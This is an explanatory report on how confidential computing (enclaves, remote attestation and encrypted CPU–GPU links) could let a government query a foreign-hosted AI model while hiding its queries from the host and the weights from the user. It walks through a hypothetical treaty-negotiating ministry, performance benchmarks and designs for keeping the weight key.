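# Confidential computing for AI models shared between hosts and governments that do not trust each other

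## Which secrets must be kept from whom?

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for running software on a machine without letting the machine's operator read the data the software is using. According to the *confidential computing* page of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, it has gained importance as organisations have moved their processing from their own data centres to the cloud and lost direct control of their data. The same techniques might let a government use an AI model that it does not hold, on machines whose operator it does not trust. The company that built the model could likewise allow it to run on machines the company does not control.

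Most governments would have to use such a model if they wanted one of the best. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use these figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* to argue that almost every other state rents its access from abroad, and that the provider's government can cut it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before supplying its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used of the two on 1 July. Confidential computing concerns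 what a foreign host can see while the service is running, and it does not prevent such a cut-off.

In a hypothetical case, the foreign ministry of a small coastal state is negotiating a fisheries treaty with a larger neighbour. Its lawyers send draft texts to a model hosted in a third country and ask which wording would let the neighbour's fleet take more than its share in a bad year. They attach the delegation's instructions, which include the quota the ministry would ultimately accept. The host country's government is on good terms with the neighbour.

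Four parties have a stake in that exchange. The ministry is the state user, which sends queries and data to a model it does not hold. The host operates the machines that run the model. The model owner holds the rights to the model and may also be the host, since some developers serve their models from their own data centres and others use a cloud company. The hardware vendor, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, made the processors.

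### What each party hides

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), reports that the largest models of mid-2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. The architecture is the order and layout of the calculations that use the weights. Someone who has the weights, the architecture and enough chips can run the model without the owner's permission and train away its safeguards, and the owner cannot recall the copy.

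A model owner may refuse to give a government a model's weights because the government may be unable to protect them from theft. RAND, the American research institute, has defined five levels of security for weights, and the top two are meant to withstand theft by state-sponsored groups or by the most capable nation-states. RAND recommends those two levels for models with dangerous capabilities, but few small governments could plausibly meet either level.

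Inference is the process of running a trained model to produce an answer. The software converts the query into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, layer after layer, until it has an output. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, so the ministry can encrypt its treaty draft on the way to the host, and the model owner can encrypt the weights on disk. But the processor needs both the draft and the weights in readable form to multiply them, and on an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine can read its memory while it does so. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires.

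So the model owner's most valuable asset and the ministry's most sensitive data must both be unencrypted on the same machine, which may belong to a third party.

| Secret | Whose it is | Who should not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Model owner | State user; host, where it is a separate company |
| Queries and answers | State user | Host, its government, model owner |
| Documents the state supplies | State user | Host, its government, model owner |
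| Pattern of use | State user | Host, its government, anyone watching the network |
| Signing keys behind the chips | Hardware vendor | Everyone else |

Documents have their own row in the table because they tend to be stored longer than queries. A service can delete a query once the model has answered it, but many services fetch supporting files from storage or keep parts of earlier prompts in a cache. The delegation's instructions could stay there long after the lawyers have finished using the model.

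Even when the content is well hidden, the host can see the pattern of use: when the ministry connects, how often, and how much text goes each way. If the ministry's traffic triples in the week before a negotiating round and then stops, the host can guess that a draft is finished. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the idea of the "panopticon effect" for financial messaging and internet infrastructure, where a state at the hub of a network can monitor the traffic passing through. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this idea to frontier AI. The hub there is easy to find because a handful of firms in one or two jurisdictions serve everyone else.

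The host needs to protect its systems more than it needs to keep secrets. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a "three-way trust dilemma" in which the model owner fears that the host will copy the model, the host fears that the owner's or customer's software is malicious and will break into its other systems, and the customer trusts neither of them with its data. The host also benefits from being unable to read the fisheries drafts, because it can say so to the ministry and, in principle, has no drafts to hand over when its own government asks.

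NVIDIA's dilemma does not count NVIDIA itself as a party. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic also counts three parties, although it lists tampering at the vendor among the risks. This simplification is reasonable for a company renting servers, but much less so between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers data centres that rival governments would have to trust jointly. Those governments would need confidence that nobody along the chip supply chain (NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel are the examples given) had inserted a vulnerability into the chips, and the paper finds it unclear what could provide that confidence. The ministry's problem is less severe because it is buying a service, not verifying an arms-control deal, but it has to rely on the same firms.

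### Where the machine stands

Under foreign hosting, the server is on territory that the host or its government controls. The weights stay there, and the ministry sends its queries to the server. A host that also owns the model has little to fear from the ministry, which never has physical access to the hardware. But the ministry's drafts are sent to a server that the host's engineers, or people sent by the host's government, can open.

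Under local hosting, the machine stands on the state user's own territory and the weights arrive encrypted. The state user, or a contractor it controls, may then also be the host. The drafts never leave the country, but the model owner has to worry about what happens to its weights in a server room it cannot visit. Physical access is a risk for the side that does not control the building, because someone who can open a server has options that a remote intruder lacks, such as chilling the memory chips so that they keep their contents long enough to be read elsewhere.

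Vendors offer both arrangements. Google Cloud markets a version of its Gemini models that runs in customers' own data centres, on NVIDIA hardware with confidential computing. In April 2026, NVIDIA described a preview of confidential virtual machines in Google's public cloud, intended to protect prompts, models and data.

A government that runs a model on its own hardware can still depend on foreign parties. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading AI inference over many operators, lists what can undermine a locally hosted model's independence: foreign authentication, model downloads, telemetry, keys held by someone else, or a remote control service that the model needs to run. If a ministry's model cannot start until a server abroad sends a key, the ministry needs permission from whoever controls the key, even though it has the hardware. This is a problem for local hosting of closed models,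 because their owners would insist on controlling the key.

For some uses, a ministry has a simpler option, which is to run an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer of such a model has published the weights, so the owner has no secret to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic capacity for running open or licensed models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for training a frontier model. The drawback is that the model is weaker. When British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. That test doesn't show whether such a gap matters for drafting treaty articles, and a ministry would do well to find out before buying anything more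 complicated.

### What confidential computing promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a machine whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The protection covers the program inside as well as the data, so an outsider can't read the data or replace the program with a version that leaks it.

In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which chip and software are running, and someone far away can check it. The ministry would use this to distinguish the enclave it was promised from an imitation.

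The signature depends on a root of trust, which consists of a secret inside the chip and the vendor's certificate for that secret. Anyone who obtains the secret can forge the statement.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work as intended for the secrets to stay protected. Designers try to make it small, because a flaw anywhere in it can defeat the other protections.

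The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the usual definition of the field, which is "the protection of data in use" through computation in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The consortium is a Linux Foundation project of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, so its members are largely the people who sell the technique. It insists on hardware because software can always be undermined from the layer below. With hardware-based protection, users no longer have to trust the operating system's makers, the service provider or the provider's administrators, but they still have to trust the chipmaker.

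The Consortium's stated aim is to limit what the "owner/operator/pwner" of a platform can reach ("pwner" is hackers' slang for someone who has broken in) until that route is "not an economically or logically viable attack". It says this is not absolute security, and that some attackers, including nation states, may weigh the costs differently.

That caveat is most of the problem for the ministry. A criminal who wants credit-card numbers will give up when the attack costs more than the cards are worth. An intelligence service that wants to know the neighbour's or the ministry's final quota already has a laboratory and doesn't need to make a profit. The Consortium says the technique should resist some physical attacks, including reading chilled memory chips and monitoring the wires between components. It excludes sophisticated attacks that need long or invasive access to the chip, such as scraping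 it down or probing it with an electron microscope. It also excludes tampering with the processor during manufacture or when its keys are created, and attacks on availability, so a host can always shut the system down.

Security specialists still rate the technique highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda written by researchers at Irregular, RAND and elsewhere and published in July, drew on a workshop where fourteen experts scored 68 candidate projects for importance. Seven of the experts came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Production-ready confidential computing came fourth with 42.73 points out of 100, and a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI came first with 46.89. A mark of four out of five counted as 10 points and a five as 100, so the order depends heavily on how many people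 gave the top mark. The project they scored was also about securing "key AI system components" such as weights and code, which protects the model owner. Protection for customer data such as the ministry's drafts comes up only in the accompanying chapter, as something that enterprise and government customers increasingly ask about. Irregular, under its old name, had co-written the white paper with Anthropic, and its researchers helped design the scoring, although RAND put the agenda through independent review.

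On cost-effectiveness, the same project scored 0.02, the lowest of the twenty for which the agenda gives figures. The formula divides importance by the effort required, then by the number of existing efforts plus one, so a hard problem that many people are already working on will score low. The difficulty is real, though. Gekker and colleagues describe the gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems as substantial. The obstacles they name include managing keys at scale and investigating an incident inside an enclave that nobody can look into.

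## How does the hardware hide data in use and prove what it is running?

When a ministry lawyer asks the model about the treaty draft, the ministry's computer encrypts the query before it leaves the building. A server abroad must then decrypt the query and run it through the model without exposing it to the host.

Large models run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. A GPU cannot run a server by itself, so a central processor (CPU) handles the network, storage and operating system, and passes work to the GPU. Queries go through both chips, so the protection has to cover both and the wiring between them.

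### Inside the confidential virtual machine

Cloud hosts divide each physical server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor creates them and divides the memory among them, and on an ordinary server it can read everything in them. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU blocks the hypervisor from accessing the memory. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization–Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

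*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how TDX protects memory with encryption and an access check. The CPU generates a separate key for each confidential virtual machine and keeps it in the memory controller, the part of the chip that handles all memory traffic. The controller encrypts each 64-byte piece of data when writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. No software can read the keys, and a technician who removes the memory chips gets only ciphertext. For the access check, an extra bit stored with each piece marks it as belonging to a confidential virtual machine. If the hypervisor tries to read a marked piece, the controller returns zeros.

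The hypervisor still decides how much memory each virtual machine gets and when it runs, but it must carry out those decisions through the TDX module, a program that Intel signs. The module is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the CPU. In its basic mode, TDX does not detect when someone with physical access to the memory overwrites a piece of data or restores an older version. A stronger mode stores a cryptographic checksum beside each piece to detect tampering.

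SEV-SNP similarly encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key and helps protect the contents from being altered by the hypervisor.

The server's network card and disks are outside this boundary, so they cannot read the private memory either. To communicate with them, the virtual machine sets aside a shared region that anything on the server can read, so its software has to encrypt whatever it puts there. The lawyer's query arrives in the shared region encrypted. The virtual machine copies it into private memory and decrypts it there with a key the host does not have.

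### Across to the GPU and back

The CPU and the GPU exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) points out that engineers often attach analysers to PCIe when they debug new hardware. A host could use the same equipment to record everything that crosses the connection. The white paper covers NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200 and B300.

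A GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the data must again pass through the shared region. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts the query and places it in a staging buffer in the shared region. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The weights take the same route when the model loads, and the answer returns by the reverse route.

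The driver and the GPU agree on a secret when the machine starts and derive their encryption keys from it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) counts 44 such keys on an H100, for different kinds and directions of traffic. Each message carries a tag that depends on its contents, so the receiver rejects a message that the host has altered. Both ends also count the messages and mix the count into the encryption. If the host records a message and resends it later, decryption fails because the count has changed.

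The query and the weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. A firewall blocks the host from the protected region, and the GPU's own components must encrypt data before writing it outside that region. NVIDIA's engineers adapted the idea from a feature that stopped people copying films during playback. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so there are no exposed wires to tap. Such designs don't try to defend against invasive attacks such as opening the package to probe it, which Gu and colleagues note would probably destroy the chip.

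NVIDIA publishes few of these details, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct much of this by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. They also tested the firewall from the host's side by trying to read every control register on an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned nonzero values. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of those registers do, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them.

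Gu and colleagues could not determine how well NVIDIA protects its CUDA software, which moves the weights and the users' data, because the code is closed. They saw it collect encryption keys but could not follow everything it did with them. In a later performance study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved 8.25 gibibytes of data from a GPU to the CPU and counted the calls to the decryption software, which processed 8.44 gibibytes. That fits with full encryption of bulk data in that direction, though it can't rule out small leaks. Gu and colleagues did find small leaks in the unencrypted bookkeeping data around certain commands.

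A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. An eavesdropper on NVLink could learn about both the query and the model. Hopper servers leave this traffic unencrypted when eight GPUs work together, because NVIDIA dropped the encryption to gain speed. Blackwell GPUs have hardware to encrypt it. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer confirms that this encryption works on servers with eight B200s. The ministry should ask which GPUs the host uses, because an eight-GPU server of either generation can pass as confidential even though Hopper leaves this link unencrypted.

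Debugging tools could bypass these protections. Hardware engineers use a port called JTAG to look inside a running chip, and programmers use performance counters, which record how busy each part of the chip is and could reveal what it is working on. In confidential mode, the GPU disables both and limits remote management tools to basic information about the card's health. Developers can switch to a mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, and the GPU's attestation report shows when this mode is in use.

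### How the machine proves its state

None of this helps the ministry unless remote attestation can show that the server is in this state. Preparation for attestation begins in the chip factory.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. AMD's CPUs derive their signing key from the chip's secret and firmware version numbers, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, and AMD supplies the matching certificate. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, Intel certifies one key for each chip, and that key certifies a second one, which signs the reports.

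A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software. If someone changes a single character of the software, the fingerprint comes out completely different. The machine measures each layer and adds the result to a register in the hardware. If the register holds *R* and the next component has the measurement *m*, the new value is

*R*(new) = hash(*R*(old), *m*).

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program cannot erase the record that it was loaded. TDX has one register for the firmware that the virtual machine starts with and four for what loads afterwards. Three of those four cover the firmware's settings, the core of the operating system and the applications, and the fourth is spare.

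The exchange between the ministry and the server then goes like this:

1. The ministry's verifier, a program that checks reports, picks a random number called a nonce and sends it to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a public key and a matching private key. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the result in a 64-byte field that the report reserves for such data.
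3. The CPU adds its measurements and security settings, and signs the report.
4. The virtual machine sends a nonce to the GPU and gets a second signed report back.
5. The verifier follows the signatures up the certificate chains to Intel or AMD and to NVIDIA. It also asks NVIDIA's online service whether the company has revoked any of the GPU's certificates.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects. NVIDIA publishes the right values for each version of its driver and firmware. For the software in the virtual machine, they have to come from whoever built it.

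If everything matches, the ministry encrypts its query with the public key from step 2, and only that virtual machine can decrypt it. A model owner can run the same check before releasing the key that decrypts its weights.

The nonce stops the host from presenting an old report made when the server was in good order. If the public key were not tied to the report, the host could pass on a genuine enclave's report, substitute its own public key, and read whatever the ministry sent.

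The virtual machine can also check the GPU, as it does with NVIDIA's standard tool. The ministry then relies on the virtual machine's software to do the check properly, so the measurements of that software matter more.

### A mock report

An invented example shows what the ministry's verifier would see. The hashes are shortened, and a real report has more fields.

| Field | In the report | Ministry's policy | Result |
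|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Chain leads to Intel's root certificate | Must be valid | Accept |
| Nonce and public key | 6f1c… | 6f1c… | Accept |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Accept |
| Version of TDX module | 7 | 6 or higher | Accept |
| Virtual firmware | a41f… | a41f… | Accept |
| Operating system core | 09bd… | 09bd… | Accept |
| Model-serving software | e77c… | 5d20… | Reject |
| GPU (separate report) | Confidential mode on, all records match | Same | Accept |

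The verifier rejects the server because of one line, so the ministry's computer never sends the query. The host may have installed a harmless update that morning, or it may have added a line that copies every query to a file. Either change would produce a new, unrelated hash, so the verifier cannot distinguish between them. The ministry has to find out what changed and either add the new hash to its list or stop using the service.

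A verifier would also reject a report with the wrong nonce or with debug mode on. Deciding which version numbers to accept takes more judgement. If Intel fixes a flaw in version 8, the ministry could insist on version 8 at once and lose the service until the host upgrades, or it could accept the known flaw for a few weeks. In AMD's description of SEV-SNP attestation, a virtual machine's owner decides whether to trust it. A small foreign ministry would need someone to maintain that policy and the list of accepted values.

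### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Automata's *AMD SEV-SNP* says that a report "does not prove that the application is bug-free" or that any outside service the application uses deserves trust. If the approved version of the serving software already contained a line that copies every query to a file, its hash would still be on the ministry's list and every check would pass. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash.

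The software may also let the wrong people in. Many hosts manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across large numbers of machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the administrator is then inside the boundary. They propose giving secrets only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and disabling the functions that could copy its memory. The ministry therefore needs to check how the host administers the virtual machine as well as how the chip protects it.

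Measurements can also miss what happens after launch. SEV-SNP measures the virtual machine only when it launches and has no equivalent of the registers TDX uses to record later measurements. Those registers show what the machine loaded, but an attacker who exploits a bug in an approved program need not load anything new, so the measurements may not reveal the attack.

The report also doesn't show where the machine is or who operates it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that Intel's and AMD's reports certify a genuine chip in a known state but contain no evidence of its location. An operator could rent an address from a reputable cloud provider but run the enclave on a server on its own premises, and the report would still be valid. The ministry might believe its query had gone to a guarded data centre when it had gone to an intelligence agency's laboratory.

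The location matters because Intel and AMD do not design their hardware to protect against active physical tampering. They assume that the building keeps attackers away from the machine, but the attestation report contains no information about the building. An attacker with physical access to the machine might even extract the signing key and forge reports. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second signature, from the cloud provider, to tie the virtual machine to a particular data centre, and they built a working version on Google Cloud. This helps a user who distrusts whoever rents the server but trusts the cloud company, which the ministry may not.

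### What the protection costs

Attestation takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for the CPU and GPU together. Their test conditions were favourable because the verifier ran on the same server and they had to skip some checks on pre-production hardware. But the server normally attests only once, at startup, so even a much slower check would not delay the lawyer's query.

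Encryption between the chips causes a continuing slowdown, and estimates of its size vary widely. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, a seller of confidential computing, ran the same workloads on a server with eight B200s with confidential mode on and off. They assumed the security worked and measured only performance. With well-configured software, the server produced about 1 to 3 per cent less text per second in confidential mode. With one popular serving program in its standard form, the loss was 34 to 39 per cent, and they estimated a general range of 30 to 40 per cent for stock software. Training a model was 10 to 13 per cent slower, although it took 24 per cent longer in one lower-precision format.

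Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), engineers at Mozilla, found an intermediate slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented a single H100 from Google Cloud and sent requests at a fixed rate to a small model and a medium-sized one. Throughput fell by about 15.0 and 17.5 per cent in confidential mode. They reported the gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divided by the speed in confidential mode, which gives the extra capacity a host would need to make up the loss. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer.

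Most of the difference between 1 per cent and 40 per cent comes from how the software gives the GPU its work. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each round of tokens takes a few milliseconds and can require close to two hundred separate commands from the CPU to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that one command takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because it has to pass through an encrypted channel. Once the GPU has the command, its calculations run at almost full speed.

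Asad and Grunseid then wrote a small test program that imitated a language model, with about 181 commands per round. When the program sent the commands one by one, each round took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When it recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single command, each round took 1.04 times as long. The extra 12 microseconds per command account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that confidential mode added to each round in the first test. They treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and with eight GPUs they measured about 31 microseconds per command.

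Real serving software cannot group its commands so neatly, and the paper calls the 1.04 figure an unrealistic lower bound. The widely used program vLLM splits its work at each layer of the model and still sent about 185 commands per round. It lost a third of its throughput when running eight requests at once. The loss shrinks when the server handles more requests at once, because each command then does more work.

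The other large slowdown on stock software comes from waiting. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still collecting the last one. In confidential mode that collection goes through the staging buffer, and the GPU sits idle until it finishes. This wait slowed the popular serving program by 34 to 39 per cent. After Asad and Grunseid moved the collection to a separate background process, the loss on a single GPU was typically around 1 per cent, and 6.5 per cent in the worst case. Such fixes were not yet standard in mid-2026.

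The Mozilla result may have the same explanation. With only one GPU there was no NVLink traffic to encrypt, so the commands and the waiting are the obvious candidates. But Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, and they say they cannot identify the cause from their data. Schambach and colleagues saw an even bigger overhead on an H200, 63 per cent with one request at a time and 35 per cent with 64. They attribute it to copying through staging buffers. Their model was small and their queries were short, so the GPU had little to do per command, and the time spent on commands could explain the overhead equally well.

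NVIDIA's own figures are close to the low end of the estimates. Its post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that a large model on B300s lost between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent of its throughput, depending on the load. The post advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but the average across its fourteen tests is nearer 96. Both low estimates come from companies that sell the technology, and both depend on software fixes that a host may not have installed.

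With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink slows the model in a way that better software can't fix, mainly while it reads the query, before it starts to write. Asad and Grunseid saw a slowdown of 14.4 per cent when a model read about a thousand tokens and wrote 256, and 1.1 per cent when it read the same amount and wrote 2,048. The ministry's lawyers will often attach a long treaty draft and ask a question with a short answer, so their slowdown may be nearer 14.4 per cent.

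Speed is unlikely to decide whether the host and the ministry use confidential computing. If the Mozilla figures held, the host would need about a fifth more hardware to serve the ministry at the same rate, a modest cost for keeping a negotiating position secret. The cost matters more to a company that serves millions of people, which might reasonably decline to pay it for every customer.

### Models too large for one server

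All of these measurements come from single servers. Asad and Grunseid state that they did not measure traffic between servers, which may be the biggest source of overhead for the largest models.

Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have 1,464. The largest models of mid-2025 already had up to a few trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a common format, a model with two trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which is too much to fit. At half a byte per weight, two trillion weights would fit but three trillion would not. Queries being processed also take up memory. The biggest model that Asad and Grunseid tested had 397 billion weights.

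When a model is spread over several servers, the GPUs normally send data to each other's memory through the network cards without involving the CPUs. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU, with encryption on the way. On the test server, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, and using more CPU cores did not make it faster. Some hosts also read queries on one server and write the answers on another, and must move large amounts of working data between the two for every request. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder in confidential mode but give no figure.

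Nobody has shown in these tests that a frontier model spread over several servers would run confidentially at an acceptable speed. The ministry would most want confidential computing for such models, since it could run a smaller open-weight model itself.

Two developments could narrow the gap. One is a standard that lets GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, without staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for this in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet offer it in June. The other is larger machines. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected area, so a much larger model could run without the slow route between servers. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance"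 at that scale, but all the benchmarks above used older hardware.

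## How can one service hide queries from the host and weights from the user?

Attestation lets the ministry check a server before sending it a draft treaty. The model owner wants a similar check before putting its weights on a machine that somebody else runs. In their 2025 white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that uses one enclave for both purposes, so the weights and drafts are readable only inside it.

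A service can protect one of these secrets without protecting the other. In the simpler arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the host decrypts each query and forwards it to the enclave. The host can therefore read every query, although it never sees the weights. A company could honestly sell this as confidential computing, so the ministry needs to ask where its queries are decrypted.

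The program inside the enclave is a loader, which fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model on whatever the user sends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the loader to contain no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. The owner therefore encrypts the model's architecture together with the weights, and the loader decrypts both only when it runs. The same loader can then run many models and should rarely need changing.

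A generic loader's measurement identifies the loader but not the model, so the ministry would see the same report if the service switched to a cheaper model. The loader could fix this by hashing the weights as it loads them and adding the hash to one of the registers that TDX keeps for later measurements.

### The exchange, message by message

Suppose the ministry uses a foreign-hosted service in which a cloud company runs the machines and a separate developer owns the model. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a master key, and leaves both encrypted items in the host's storage. The master key stays in a key service, a program that holds keys and controls who may use them.

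The messages below follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with a nonce in each check.

1. Host to enclave: the host starts the loader in a confidential virtual machine and passes it the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
2. Key service to enclave: the key service sends a nonce.
3. Enclave to key service: the enclave creates a public key and a matching private key. It sends signed reports on the CPU and GPU, tied to the nonce and the public key, along with the encrypted data key.
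4. Key service to enclave: the key service compares the reports with the owner's policy. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The enclave can now decrypt the weights and load the model.
5. Ministry to enclave: the ministry's verifier sends a nonce of its own.
6. Enclave to ministry: the enclave sends a fresh report, tied to that nonce and to a public key for queries.
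7. Ministry to enclave: the verifier compares the report with the ministry's own list. If it matches, the ministry's computer encrypts the treaty draft and the lawyer's question so that only the enclave can read them.
8. Enclave to ministry: the enclave returns the model's answer, encrypted for the ministry.

The enclave connects to the outside only through the host, so the host carries all these messages but cannot read the secrets in them.

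| Party | What it checks | What it never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The reports in message 3, through its key service | Drafts, questions and answers |
| Ministry | The report in message 6, with its own verifier | Weights, architecture and the data key |
| Host | That it is starting the agreed loader, and that the loader has no other connection | Any of these in readable form |

The ministry needs to check the loader itself, because the owner might approve one that protects the weights but sends the owner a copy of every query. Likewise, the ministry might approve a loader that leaks the weights. The service works only if both approve the same loader.

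Researchers have built the ministry's side of the exchange. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a chat program that checks an H100's attestation, agrees on a shared secret with the enclave and encrypts each message. With a medium-sized model and long inputs, the enclave added less than 1 per cent to the waiting time. The group released its code for measuring speed and warns that nobody has audited it.

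### Where the weight key is kept

Anyone who controls the key service can decrypt the weights if they also obtain the encrypted file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the service.

| Place | Who could cheat | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Host's cloud | The host, or anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account | The owner has to trust the host after all |
| Owner's own machine | Someone who breaks into that machine or fools its checks | The owner must build and defend the service |
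| Inside the enclave | Someone who defeats the enclave or gets a bad program approved | The key may disappear when the enclave stops |

The host's cloud is the most convenient place to keep the key to the weights, since some cloud companies sell key services that can already check enclave reports. But a thief who took over the owner's cloud administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, look up which key protects them, add himself to the key's policy and ask the service to decrypt them, without attacking the enclave. The host could do the same without stealing a password, because it runs the key service.

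If the owner runs the key service on its own machine, the host can no longer edit the policy, but the owner must write software that checks attestation reports correctly. If that software fails to validate the signature properly, it could release the key to a malicious program. The key also has to travel over the internet, which adds another connection to defend.

This second arrangement gives the owner the power over the ministry that *DICOMPUTE* warned about, because the model cannot start without a key from abroad. For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to load the weights. If the server restarted the night before a negotiating session, the ministry's lawyers might have to wait for the owner's staff to reconnect the service.

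In the third arrangement, the enclave generates the key and never releases it, so no administrator can release it by changing a setting in a cloud account. However, some types of enclave have no permanent storage and cannot regenerate the same secret after a restart. The designers may then have to keep one enclave running continuously with the key in its encrypted memory. A power failure could make the copy of the weights encrypted with that key useless.

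None of these choices exposes the ministry's drafts, because the ministry encrypts them with a public key and only the enclave holds the matching private key. The choice still matters to the ministry, because an owner that fears its weights could be exposed may not offer the model at all.

### What the highest security levels require

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require the third arrangement. RAND defined SL4 in 2024 as security that can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The most capable states can carry out more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 is meant to protect against the handful of operations that those states give top priority.

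RAND requires an enclave at SL4 to withstand physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the enclave and exist nowhere else. The enclave may run only signed code that auditors have approved in advance, and that code must output only the model's answers. SL5 keeps these requirements and adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any backup way to recover a key.

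The key is isolated because RAND no longer trusts software at this level and wants hardware to enforce every critical safeguard. A policy in an ordinary key service is a software setting that some employee has permission to change. An intelligence agency could bribe that employee, threaten the employee's family or steal the password. If the key exists only in the enclave, no employee can hand it over.

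Running the key service in an enclave does not by itself meet the condition. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post from Confidential AI, where Asad and Grunseid work, describes a key broker that runs in its own confidential virtual machine. The model provider encrypts the weights and then sends the key to the broker, so the key originates outside the broker and the provider could keep a copy. That may be adequate for the post's example, a company licensing a specialised model to a customer, but it does not satisfy RAND's wording.

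Another problem is that the owner's data centre holds a readable copy of the weights before encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of very dangerous models either destroy every readable copy straight after encryption or train the model inside an enclave from the start. Either way, the owner could not read its own model.

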